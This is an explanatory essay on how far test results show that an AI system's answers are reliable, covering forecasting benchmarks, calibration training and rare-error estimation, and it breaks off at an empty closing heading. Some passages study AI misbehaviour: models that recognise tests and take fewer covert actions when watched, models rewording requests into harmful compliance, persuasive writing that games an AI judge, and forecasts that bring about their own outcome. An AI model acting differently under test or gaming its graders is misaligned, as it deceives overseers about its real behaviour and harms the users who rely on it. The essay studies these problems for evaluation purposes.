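A tester can mark an answer only when somebody already knows the truth, or soon will. The patient's question about the antibiotic may not meet that condition. To apply a test result to it, we have to assume that the same process produced the new answer and the marked ones. Philosophers have found it hard to say what "the same process" means.

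### One answer, many processes

Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, describe a woman called Smith who sees a maple tree through a window and believes that there is a maple nearby. The events in her eyes and brain happen only once, so reliability has to belong to a type of process, as Goldman had said. But the same events belong to many types. Seeing in general is fairly reliable, and recognising a maple by its distinctive leaves is more reliable still. Smith is also identifying a tree behind a solid obstruction, which is generally unreliable, although her obstruction is a transparent window. The generality problem is that a reliabilist has to say which type counts before saying whether her belief is justified.

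The patient's answer also belongs to many types. The figures here are invented.

| Type of process | Marked answers | Share right |
|---|---|---|
| Model answers | 10,000 | 85% |
| Medical answers | 1,000 | 90% |
| Answers about rare drugs in long chats | 25 | 60% |
| This one answer | 1 | 0% or 100% |

If the patient takes a rare drug and has been chatting for an hour, 60% seems more relevant than 90%. But the 60% comes from only 25 answers, 15 of them right, which is compatible with a true rate from about 39% to 79%. Narrower types fit the case better but have less data. The narrowest type contains only this answer, so its reliability depends entirely on whether the answer is true.

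Conee and Feldman set three conditions for a solution. It must follow a general principle, since anyone can pick a type for each case that gives the verdict they want. The reliability of each type must plausibly match how justified the beliefs are. And the solution can't bring in a rival theory under another name, for instance by making "belief based on adequate evidence" one of the types. They argue that everyday categories fail because each belief falls under many of them and beliefs in one category differ too much in how justified they are. A hasty glance is enough to learn that there is a tree in the garden, but not how many leaves it has. Scientific categories don't single out one type either, since a visual process is also an electrochemical one. Conee and Feldman call the prospects for a solution "worse than bleak".

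In practice, the first condition would require a company to name the question population before the test. Otherwise, the company could choose the most flattering row of the table afterwards, advertise the 90%, and call its product a medical assistant.

#### Letting the statistics decide

In 2004 the philosopher James Beebe proposed a rule for choosing the type. We start with all the cases in which the same kind of system solves the same kind of problem by the same procedure. If some feature, such as the rarity of the drug, changes the share of true beliefs, we split the type by that feature, and we continue until no remaining feature makes a difference. The drug's rarity and the length of the chat would be part of the relevant type, but the day of the week presumably wouldn't.

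Dutant and Olsson (2013), in *Is There a Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem?*, prove that the rule either fails to settle on a type or makes reliability equivalent to truth. Suppose it stops at a type with 60% right answers. Being right is itself a feature of some of those answers, and splitting by it gives one group that is 100% right and another that is 0% right, so the rule should not have stopped. It can stop only at a type whose reliability is 100% or 0%. Every true belief, including a lucky guess, would then count as reliably formed.

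Ignoring small differences doesn't prevent the split. In any mixed type, the accuracy of either the right answers or the wrong ones differs from the average by at least 50 percentage points, which is more than any sensible threshold. It works better to forbid features that refer to the outcome itself, but Dutant and Olsson give an example that this rule may still allow. Smith calls any tree with biggish leaves a maple. Her method is poor, yet it mostly gives true beliefs where maples grow, and "near maples" doesn't obviously refer to whether her belief is true. Similarly, a model that calls every drug pair harmless would seem reliable in a hospital whose pharmacists had already removed the dangerous combinations.

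Some philosophers reply that every theory of justification has this problem, or that the relevant type depends on the context. Another reply, which Dutant and Olsson attribute to Wunderlich, is that each belief has a list of reliabilities, one for each type. A tester can do something similar by reporting results for several populations that a user can recognise in advance. Multicalibration applies the same idea to credences.

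### When the questions change

A model may face a different mix of questions in use than in the test. If it correctly answers 90% of questions about common drugs and 70% of questions about rare ones, its accuracy is 86% on a test where 80% of the questions concern common drugs. In a clinic where 70% of the questions concern rare drugs, its accuracy falls to 76%. A tester who knows the clinic's mix can correct for this, provided the model's accuracy on each kind of question stays the same.

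A model's credences can be wrong in actual use even when it interprets the evidence as well as it did in the test. Suppose 70% of the drug pairs in a test are harmless, and the model's 90% credence that a pair is harmless is calibrated there. The evidence about such a pair has raised the odds that it is harmless from 7:3 to 9:1, multiplying them by about 3.9. On a ward where doctors ask only about worrying combinations, perhaps 40% of pairs are harmless. The same evidence should then raise the odds from 4:6 to about 2.6:1, a credence of 72%. A model that still assigns 90% is overconfident by 18 points.

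Even rewording questions can change the population. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely small open models were to comply with 309 harmful requests. They then had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to trick the models. Some rewordings changed the probability of compliance by several orders of magnitude, in one case raising it from about one in a million to 19%. That was the worst of 25 wordings, but real users also phrase the same question in many ways.

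Some questions are too hard for a tester to mark, and accuracy on easier questions may not predict accuracy on these. A model might get 95% of easy questions right, 85% of moderate ones and 70% of the hardest that can be marked, but its accuracy at the next level could still be 50% or 20%. Its confidence may not fall along with its accuracy. The model that Khaitan and colleagues tested was far too confident about open conjectures. They could discover this only because people can check a proof without knowing the answer beforehand. Answers to most hard questions can't be checked that way.

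A test also overstates reliability if the model saw the questions in training, which is called contamination. Suppose a model has memorised 30% of a test and gets 98% of those questions right, but only 70% of the others. Its score is 78%, eight points higher than its accuracy on new questions. A tester can check for contamination by comparing the model's scores on questions published before and after its training data ends, but a lower score on the newer questions might only mean that they are harder.

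### Forecasting

Questions about the future solve part of this problem. Nobody knows the answer when the model responds, so the model can't have memorised it, and the tester can mark the response once the answer is known. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, therefore sees no risk of contamination in ForecastBench, an ongoing test from the Forecasting Research Institute. Some of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction sites such as Polymarket, and a program generates the others from statistical series, for instance by asking whether a share price will rise.

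The Forecasting Research Institute compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting. In *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, it reports that several systems are statistically indistinguishable from them. The p-value for the best system, from the company Cassi AI, is 0.41, meaning that if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least this large would arise by chance 41% of the time. The p-values for the xAI and Google DeepMind entries are between 0.14 and 0.16. None of these results establishes that the systems are as accurate as the superforecasters.

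The superforecasters last made forecasts for the test in 2024. An earlier post, the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, explains that they and the latest models have no questions in common, so the institute adjusts scores for question difficulty. Suppose the superforecasters beat some reference forecaster by 0.02 Brier points in 2024, and a model beats the same reference by 0.02 in 2026. The model and the superforecasters are equally good only if the reference forecaster is as good in 2026 as it was in 2024. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the models are being compared with a human baseline that hasn't been updated since 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and has an interest in the result, but the institute also warns that its extrapolation becomes less reliable with time. The institute planned a new round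 with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

Results also depend on the kind of question. Models caught up with superforecasters first on statistical questions, where looking up data and computing base rates helps a lot. Earlier in 2026, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reported that superforecasters still led 80.3 to 75.8 on market questions, which often concern one-off events. These scores use the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score) before the adjustment for difficulty, so always saying 50% scores 50. By July, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters on market questions as well.

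Metaculus makes a more direct comparison by giving the same new questions to ten of its professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. Wilson (2026) analyses the spring tournament in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*. The organisers hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots and chose the bot team by its results on other questions. When the answer to a yes-or-no question turns out to be yes, the bot team scores 100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability), so a negative average means the professionals did better.

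| Tournament | Bot team's average score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives a p-value of 0.935 for the last gap. Combined with the size of the gap, this implies a 95% interval of about six points in either direction. The probabilities that the bots gave to what happened could therefore still be, on average, about 6% lower or higher than the professionals', such as 47% where the professionals said 50%. The four best individual forecasters were all human, and a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. The near-tie therefore describes a selected team of specialised systems, which is a different type of process from the patient's chatbot.

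AI systems have also done well in open competition. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that in September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and others came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) likens such placings to exhibition results rather than strict head-to-head tests. Its author works with one of the competing firms.

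#### Forecasting the past

Waiting for outcomes is slow, so developers also run backtests, in which a system forecasts past events as if they had not happened yet. Information from after the forecast date can reach the system, a problem called leakage.

In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, Murphy (2026) backtested an agent on 400 ForecastBench questions from October and November 2025. The agent searches for information in up to ten steps, and at each step it updates a structured note with a probability, the main evidence on either side and open questions. By default, Murphy combines five independent runs. With Gemini 3.1 Pro as the underlying model, the agent scored 73.3 on the Brier Index, compared with 70.8 for Cassi's system at the time and 69.9 for a baseline that used only market prices and historical base rates. On market questions, all the AI systems could see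 the market price, so part of the agent's high score came from the crowd's forecasts, which the price reflects. The agent did not beat the baseline on these questions by a statistically significant margin.

The structured note raised the overall score by 3.0 points with Gemini 3.1 Pro and by 2.0 with the smaller Gemini 3 Flash. With GPT-5.4 the score fell by 0.4, which may be due to chance. Murphy also tried applying Bayes' rule explicitly, using the model's own estimates of the strength of each piece of evidence. This was less accurate than letting the model revise its probability informally.

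Murphy used four defences against leakage. The search engine returned only pages dated before the forecast, a second model removed results containing information from after that date, the data tools stopped at the forecast date, and the agent couldn't open the pages used to settle the questions. An audit by another model still found later information in 1.5% of the remaining search results. If a run kept 30 results and leaks were independent, 36% of runs would contain at least one. Leaks are probably concentrated in fewer runs, and many would not reveal the outcome. But the rival systems had submitted their forecasts before the events, so any leak could help only Murphy's agent. The agent also used a newer underlying model than its rivals could have used, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of its design.

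### From months to decades

Human forecasts, at least, get worse as the horizon lengthens. The Hindustan Times article cites a 2015 study in which superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead about as reliably as ordinary forecasters predicted events 60 days ahead. Tests on short horizons can also miss errors that matter greatly on long ones. Suppose a kind of disaster has a 2% chance of happening each year, and a model's estimate is 1%. Over 300 independent one-year questions, the estimate implies an average of three disasters and the true average is six, a difference that random variation could easily hide. Over 50 years, the estimate implies a 39% chance of at least one disaster, while the true chance is 64%.

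*The AI Forecasting Agenda*, by the blogger Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, lists other kinds of question to which good results may not extend. One kind is conditional questions, such as how likely a stock market crash is if a given party wins an election. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on these. Causal questions are harder still, because a bad economy might bring a party to power rather than result from its win. Researchers can't observe what would have happened otherwise in the real world, so the institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game in which they can reload a saved position, change one thing and play on.

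Questions about AI itself are another exception. Both human and AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated its progress. In the summer of 2026, for instance, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics, that year. Alexander reports two explanations. The usual method of starting from historical base rates may fail in this field. Or the misses may amount to one large error, since AI capabilities tend to advance together. If the errors on 100 such questions had a pairwise correlation of 0.3, their average would be about as informative as the average of three independent errors. A hundred failures or successes would then be weaker evidence about the method than they seem.

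One could test a model's long-range forecasts by removing all its knowledge of recent decades and asking it to predict what happened in them. Alexander calls this the ideal experiment, but it would need much stricter protection against leakage than a backtest over a few months, because almost any modern text reveals something about what happened. The test would also provide few independent cases, since one war or financial crisis can decide many questions at once.

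No event will settle moral and philosophical questions, such as whether it is wrong to eat animals or whether mathematical objects exist. A tester could ask a model to predict what philosophers will think in 2050, but a model that predicted this perfectly might only be good at predicting philosophers. Testers can still measure coherence, response to argument and resistance to flattery, though a model could pass all of these tests with false answers. A good forecasting record supports a model's moral judgement only if the same type of process produces both. The generality problem is hardest to solve here because, without known answers to moral questions, testers can't compare the model's accuracy on them with its accuracy on forecasts.

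### Errors too rare to see

A tester who asks 300 independent questions and finds no errors can rule out error rates above about 1% with 95% confidence, because a system with a 1% error rate would have only a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of answering them all correctly. A hospital that asks such a system 2,000 questions a day could still get about 20 wrong answers daily. More generally, the upper limit on the error rate is about 3 divided by the number of trials, so ruling out a rate above one in a million takes three million trials without an error.

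The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. If the tester asked about 30 drug pairs ten times each, and the model gave the same answer about a pair every time, there were really only 30 trials, and the limit is nearly 10%. The calculation also assumes that the marking catches every error. If it catches only half, the limit doubles.

Angell and colleagues found a cheaper way to measure rare outputs. Suppose a model gives a certain dangerous reply once in 10,000 answers. A sample of 500 answers would contain no such reply 95% of the time. Angell and colleagues instead change the model's activations so that it gives bad replies more often, and correct for the change afterwards. If the altered model gives the dangerous reply in 20% of answers, each occurrence counts for 0.0001/0.2, or 1/2,000. A sample of 500 would contain about 100 of them, and the estimate is

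(100 × 1/2,000) / 500 = 1/10,000

The researchers altered each model by averaging its activations over harmful examples and over harmless ones, then adding the difference to its activations as it wrote. On five small open models, the estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Many requests could produce a harmful answer, even if only rarely. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when asked once at the least random setting, but to 74% of them at least once in 10,000 attempts per request. The method also worked for invented facts and sycophancy, though these tests covered only two models and 20 leading questions for each fault.

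The method requires access to a model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on most commercial systems, and another model has to judge which outputs are bad. Some of the estimates are as low as five in a trillion, too low for 10,000 ordinary samples to confirm. The method also measures rare answers to a given question, but a model with a fixed misconception about a rare drug gives the same wrong answer every time, and the error stays hidden until someone asks about that drug.

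Angell and colleagues partly addressed the problem of unseen questions by estimating how bad the worst of them would be. If 1% of questions have a failure rate above 10%, the chance that a set of 300 includes at least one of them is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or 95%. Their predictions fitted well when they used 30% of the reworded requests to predict the rest. But they divided the rewordings at random, so versions of the same request would usually have ended up in both groups. Real users' questions could differ far more from the ones tested.

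### When a model recognises a test

Both the 1% limit and the estimates of rare failures are valid only if a model treats a test question like any other. Test questions are often tidier than real ones, and a capable model may detect the difference. Suppose a model never gives careless answers when it recognises a test and gives them 2% of the time otherwise. If it recognises 90% of test questions, the tester will measure a rate of 0.2%, a tenth of the rate that users experience. A larger test of the same kind would make the measurement more precise but would not correct this error.

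In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, published results on training models not to take covert actions, such as secretly withholding information. The rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested, and the researchers found that this awareness made covert actions rarer. The rate in ordinary use could therefore be higher than 0.4%.

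Testers can make a model less likely to recognize a test by taking questions from real conversations, with the users' permission, and keeping the typing errors and irrelevant details. They can also mix test questions with ordinary ones and check whether the model, or another program, can tell them apart. If neither can, the model has less opportunity to behave differently in the test, though it may still detect a difference that the check missed.

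## What happens when a system is trained to pass the tests?

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can raise the score but can't lower it. If a model's best answer has only a 10% chance of being right, it can expect 0.1 points for giving that answer and 0 for saying that it doesn't know. Training a model to score well on these tests therefore trains it to answer every question.

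A penalty for errors changes this. If a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, a model with confidence p can expect

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering, which is above zero only when p is greater than t. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 3. A model that is 80% confident expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 and should answer. A model that is 70% confident expects 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 and should say that it doesn't know.

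### Marking and invented facts

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that the way tests are usually marked helps to explain why models still produce plausible falsehoods, an error known as hallucination. They trace its origin to the initial training, in which a model learns to predict text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can learn one only from the training text. If 20% of the birthdays in that text appear exactly once, a standard statistical estimate suggests that about 20% of the birthdays the model might have to state are missing from it. A model that imitates the text closely will produce dates for those people too. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, such a model will get at least roughly 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the training text contains no errors.

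Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but the best-known tests discourage this. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave only partial credit. They expect new tests designed to detect hallucination to have little effect while these benchmarks dominate the leaderboards. They propose adding penalties for wrong answers to the existing benchmarks and stating the penalty in each question, so that a model can adjust its caution accordingly.

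Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested how marking affects the choice between two versions of a system. They put 4,326 short factual questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, all since replaced by newer models. One version added a check in which the model answered twice and withheld its answer if the two replies disagreed. The check reduced errors but also lost some right answers, so the version without it scored higher on accuracy alone. When the prompt stated the marking scheme, the check improved every model's score at error penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. At a penalty of 0, however, the model never withheld an answer and instead chose the better of its two replies.

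Without the check, all four models had negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than three quarters of the answers a model gave were right. The models would have scored higher by declining every question, although the prompt stated the credit for declining.

The experiment shows which version each marking scheme favours, but it doesn't show how much of current models' hallucination comes from marking. Measuring that would require training the same model under both schemes. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) treats marking as amplifying a baseline rate of hallucination that comes from flawed data and from limits on what any model can learn. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the research for a wider audience, replies to the claim that hallucinations are inevitable by pointing out that a model can abstain.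 Both can be right, because a model that can't know every birthday can still decline to state the ones it doesn't know.

### Rewarding honest confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to give an answer and a stated confidence q, with the reward

correct − (q − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score. Suppose the model's best answer has a 70% chance of being right. Stating 0.7 gives an expected reward of 0.7 − 0.21 = 0.49, while stating 1 gives 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. An answer with a probability p of being right earns p² on average if the model states p honestly, so the model also does best by choosing its most probable answer.

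The reward for being right is essential because the Brier score alone would favor deliberately absurd answers. The honest 70% answer would receive an average penalty of 0.21, while an absurd answer given with 0% confidence would receive none. Damani and colleagues warn that larger models may learn to give such answers under earlier methods that rewarded only calibration. The logarithmic score can cause the same problem even with the reward for being right. At a 60% chance of success, the expected reward is 0.60 and the expected logarithmic penalty is 0.67, so the absurd answer would again score higher.

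The main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B, a small and now old model, and 20,000 questions that require facts from more than one paragraph. Some questions came without the necessary paragraphs, so the model often had reason to be unsure. The familiar test questions came from the same collection as the training questions, and the unfamiliar ones came from six others, including trivia, mathematics and science. ECE is the expected calibration error.

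| Training | Accuracy, familiar | ECE, familiar | Accuracy, unfamiliar | ECE, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| The same, plus a second model to judge confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Reward for right answers and honest confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

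The model rewarded only for right answers had calibration errors of 0.37 and 0.46. These equal its error rates, as they would if it had stated 100% confidence every time. But it was never trained to state a confidence, so the version with a second model is a fairer comparison. Compared with that version, the combined reward lowered calibration error by only 0.04 on familiar questions and 0.03 on unfamiliar ones. It did separate right from wrong answers better on unfamiliar questions, with an AUROC of 0.68 compared with 0.58.

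Much of the improvement did not carry over to new kinds of question, where stated confidence still differed from accuracy by about 21 points on average. A developer who reported only results on familiar questions would therefore have greatly overstated the model's calibration. In a second experiment, on mathematics, one version first learned to imitate another model's written analyses of uncertainty. It had the lowest calibration error on unfamiliar questions but got only 43.8% of them right, compared with 50.9% without that step.

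The training also improved coherence, which it did not reward directly. Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to each question and added up the model's average confidence in each different answer. The total was usually close to 100% on familiar questions. On other sets of questions it was often above 100%, but by less than for the model trained only to answer correctly.

### Imitating an ideal reasoner

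A developer can also train a model to copy a program that follows Bayes' rule. Qiu and a team of other researchers did this with a five-round game. In each round, an assistant recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the user preferred. The user has fixed but hidden preferences about departure time, duration, stops and price. The Bayesian program assigns a probability to every combination of preferences, revises the probabilities after each round and recommends the flight with the highest expected value. The researchers trained one copy of a language model to reproduce the program's recommendations and another to predict the user's true choices.

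The program's recommendations are sometimes wrong, but they may still be better to train on than the true answers. Before the first choice, nobody can know what the user prefers, so the true answer contains information the model couldn't have worked out. The program's recommendation always depends on the evidence available at that point.

*Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) examined these models, mainly the versions built on Google's Gemma-2 9B. The Bayes-trained model agreed with the Bayesian program 84% of the time and the answer-trained model 69%, compared with 33% for guessing. This score favours the Bayes-trained model, because agreeing with the program is what it was trained to do. But its mistakes were also more sensible. When it missed the program's first choice, it gave an average probability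 of 52% to the program's second choice and 17% to its last, compared with 48% and 26% for the answer-trained model.

To find where the remaining errors came from, Tsvilodub and colleagues used probes to read each model's beliefs about the user's preferences from its activations, then had the Bayesian program choose flights based on those beliefs. With the Bayes-trained model's beliefs, the program made the ideal recommendation 86% of the time, only two percentage points above the model itself. With the answer-trained model's beliefs, it did so 78% of the time, nine points above that model.

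They call the Bayes-trained model "as Bayesian as its beliefs allow" because it makes nearly the best possible use of the beliefs that the probes find. Its remaining errors therefore come mostly from those beliefs, or from faults in the probes. The beliefs themselves may still be inaccurate. A model that had the user's preferences backwards would also fit the description if it consistently recommended flights based on those mistaken preferences.

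The Bayes-trained model's beliefs also seem to affect what it does. When Tsvilodub and colleagues changed its activations to insert a different belief, its recommendations responded correctly 77% of the time, giving equal weight to cases where the recommendation should have changed and cases where it should have stayed the same. The answer-trained model's recommendations responded correctly 52% of the time, which is close to chance. The effect required changes across eight layers and dozens of tokens, and the experiment covers only one narrow task.

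How closely a student model copies its teacher is weak evidence of how good the teacher is. In *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026), models learned question-asking games either from Bayesian teachers or from Llama-3.1-70B. Llama succeeded in only 0.2% of games about a hidden circuit and 7.8% of games about films. But its students had the lowest imitation error because Llama was predictable, beginning 38% of the film games with the same pair of films. A developer who looked only at imitation error would have chosen Llama over the Bayesian teachers.

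### Training for coherence

When nobody can supply the right answers, a developer can still penalise a model for contradicting itself. The most ambitious plan of this kind is Scientist AI, from LawZero, a research organisation founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes its central component, the Predictor, which would estimate the probability that a statement is true given a fixed body of data.

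The data would distinguish facts from claims. A web page that calls the patient's two drugs safe would enter the data as "this page claims that the drugs are safe". Whether they are safe would be a separate statement with its own probability, which the Predictor would have to estimate to explain why the page makes the claim. Only direct measurements, computations and proofs would enter as facts. *Latent Coherence* explains that the training objective penalises inconsistent probabilities among such unobserved statements, and that only the Bayesian posterior minimises this objective.

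Bengio and colleagues also require that training never reward a Predictor for what happens after people use its answers, which would remove any incentive to flatter them. From this rule they derive a limit on the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one that would cause a specified harm with more than a set probability, even behind a safety filter:

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

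Here R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any level of training error, before training favours some Predictors over others. C is the most that training could multiply that share by. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the limit would be one in 10,000.

The formula is useful only if R and C are both small. Bengio and colleagues argue that they are, but give no measurements. They argue that R is small because the harms they consider would require a Predictor to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions, and that C is small because nothing in training selects for such a pattern, although it could still arise by accident. The guarantee also assumes that nobody has manipulated the data or the prior.

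Even if these assumptions hold, the guarantee doesn't cover honest mistakes or deliberate misuse. It also measures danger by the ideal posterior rather than the truth, so even the ideal Predictor may miss a hazard if the data lack the information needed to recognise it. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a network might hold beliefs it can't express in words, which the consistency checks would not test. Their paper is theoretical and sets requirements for separating facts from claims, but it doesn't supply a finished method. *Latent Coherence* tested models that had not been trained this way, so its results give a baseline for a future Predictor but no evidence about how well one would work.

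### Truth and its substitutes as targets

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. The danger is smallest when the target is truth. If a developer uses a proper scoring rule to score a model's credences against checked outcomes, the model can generally improve its expected score only by finding better information or reporting its confidence more honestly.

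Such training can still go wrong if the questions are too narrow, as the results on unfamiliar questions showed, or if the answer key contains errors. A forecast can also influence the outcome used to score it. Suppose a bank's customers react so strongly to a model's forecasts that the chance of the bank failing always equals the forecast. Every forecast would then be calibrated. But a forecast of 50% would have an expected Brier score of 0.25, while forecasts of 1% and 99% would both score about 0.01, which is better. Training would therefore reward the model for making the outcome predictable, even by causing the bank to fail.

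One response is to reward forecasters for beating each other, since a more predictable outcome helps both competitors equally. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) reports that this competition encouraged honest forecasts of what would happen under different choices, but only in a toy environment and assuming that all forecasters had the same information. Scientist AI avoids the incentive to make outcomes more predictable by not rewarding the Predictor for the effects of its own forecasts.

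Coherence is only a proxy for truth. Suppose three claims about the patient's drugs must all be true or all be false, and they are in fact true. A model gives them credences of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.2, for a total squared error of 1.29. Moving all three to their average, 0.43, or to 0.01 would remove the inconsistency, but the first change lowers the error to 0.96 and the second raises it to 2.94. A penalty for incoherence alone is the same for both solutions, so training on it could leave the model consistently and confidently wrong.

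Scientist AI's objective has some protection against this, because the Predictor's answers must also explain the data. A falsehood that contradicts direct measurements would score badly. The protection is weaker where the data consist mostly of claims. If a thousand web pages call the combination safe, it may be safe, or the pages may all repeat an error from the same leaflet. Bengio and colleagues assume that the objective will usually favor true explanations, because one fact can explain claims in many sources, but they say this premise still needs testing.

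Training can also reward a judge's approval in place of accuracy. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 answers right, and a judge approves all of these and 10% of the wrong ones. The model's score is 73. If training teaches the model to write more persuasively, so that the judge approves 60% of its wrong answers, the score rises to 88 while accuracy stays at 70%. The training has made a fairly accurate judge much less accurate. This matters in practice because four of the ten benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined use language models as graders.

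### Keeping some tests out of training

A developer who trains a system on one property can look for such failures by testing another. The table lists ways a system can meet a training target without forming better beliefs, and tests that would reveal this if the developer kept them out of training.

| Training target | A way to satisfy it | A test that would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Low calibration error | State the same confidence for every answer | Whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones |
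| Unpredictable changes of credence | Never change a credence | New evidence of known strength |
| Coherence | Give consistent falsehoods | Checked questions on the same subjects |
| Resistance to users' wrong suggestions | Reject every suggestion | Correct suggestions from a reliable source |
| A judge's approval | Write persuasively | Proofs, measurements or later outcomes |

Checking even a few questions can expose consistent falsehoods if the questions cover enough subjects. If a system is consistently wrong about a fifth of all subjects, a random sample of 30 subjects will almost certainly include at least one of them. This doesn't help with subjects where nobody can check any answer.

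A model's response to stated penalties needs a similar test. The model might learn to decline questions whenever a prompt mentions a penalty of 3, but still guess when a patient asks about two drugs without stating a penalty. A tester could use penalties that never occurred in training, and also describe the stakes in ordinary words, such as "a mistake could cause serious bleeding."

A test can become a target even if no model trains on it, because developers may use it to choose among many versions of a model. The highest score is partly due to luck, as it is when choosing among many prompts. If 20 versions each have a true accuracy of 70% and their errors are unrelated, the highest score on 100 held-out questions will average about 79%. The developer therefore needs to test the chosen version on a separate set of questions that wasn't used to choose it.

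## Is a good test record enough, or must the process itself be examined?

A test can measure how often a system is right without showing why. Suppose two systems answer questions about drug pairs, and each gets 95% right on questions kept out of its training. The first works from how the body breaks down each drug. The second relies mostly on a warning code that a drug database prints beside risky entries, and the publisher will drop the code next year. The first system will still be right 95% of the time, but the second will fall to, say, 70%. Anyone who has only the test records must make the same forecast for both. If half of all such systems rely on the code, the best forecast is 82.5%, which is wrong by 12.5 points for each system.

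Testing the system with and without the code would reveal the difference, but the tester would first have to suspect that the code matters. Philosophers disagree about whether users need to know how a system reaches its answers or can rely on evidence from outside it.

### Evidence from outside the system

The philosopher Juan Durán defends relying on outside evidence, a view called computational reliabilism. In *Beyond Transparency*, Durán (2026) holds that an algorithm's output is justified if the algorithm is reliable, and that "reliability indicators" can show that it is reliable without revealing its inner workings. Some indicators concern technical performance, such as validation against real data and a history of success with similar methods. Others concern scientific practice, such as whether experts shaped the design and whether it fits established knowledge. The rest are social,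 such as debate, replication and clinical trials.

The case for relying on a test record is that people already rely on many things they can't inspect. A patient trusts a pharmacist because of exams, a licence and colleagues who would notice mistakes, without knowing anything about the pharmacist's brain. No one can inspect every step of a large computation either, and for this reason the philosopher Paul Humphreys concluded in 2004 that computational science had to give up the demand for transparency.

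Durán doesn't think a good test record is enough either. His main example is a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to tell criminals from non-criminals using about 1,850 ID photos. It had an AUROC of 0.954, which Durán describes as being right about 95% of the time, though AUROC doesn't measure that. When Wu and Zhang retrained the network on randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, so the original network had found a real pattern in the photos. But nothing connected that pattern to any theory of crime, and Durán concludes that nobody had good reason to believe the network's classifications.

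The transparency view requires a user to know how the algorithm arrived at its output and to have reasons to believe that account. For instance, a method called LIME can show that a program predicted flu because of a patient's sneezing and headache, even though the absence of fatigue counted against flu. The best argument for the view is that test records can't include future conditions, and knowing what an answer depends on helps to predict when the system will stop working.

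Durán objects that transparency would have supported Wu and Zhang, who could point to the features behind each of their network's verdicts. He calls this justification circular, because it defends an output by citing the functions that produced it. But inspection can also give reasons for distrust. Learning that a network judges criminality by the curve of a person's mouth is a good reason to ignore it. Durán concedes in a footnote that a defender of transparency could make this kind of argument.

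In another of his cases, a neural network predicted that pneumonia patients with asthma were at low risk. This was statistically accurate, but it reflected differences in the care that patients received, while doctors assumed that the predictions were for patients given the same care. If a hospital relied on the prediction and sent asthma patients home, those patients could lose the care that had kept their risk low, and the pattern would then disappear.

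Fit with established knowledge is also hard to assess in a language model. Durán contrasts Wu and Zhang's network with BenevolentAI, a system that proposed the arthritis drug baricitinib as a treatment for COVID-19. Its developers had built in known relations between diseases, genes and drugs. A language model learns pharmacology from text instead. Durán accepts that experts can justify the output of such a system afterwards by checking it against other knowledge, but this takes too long for a patient who needs an answer the same night.

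### Rare but serious errors

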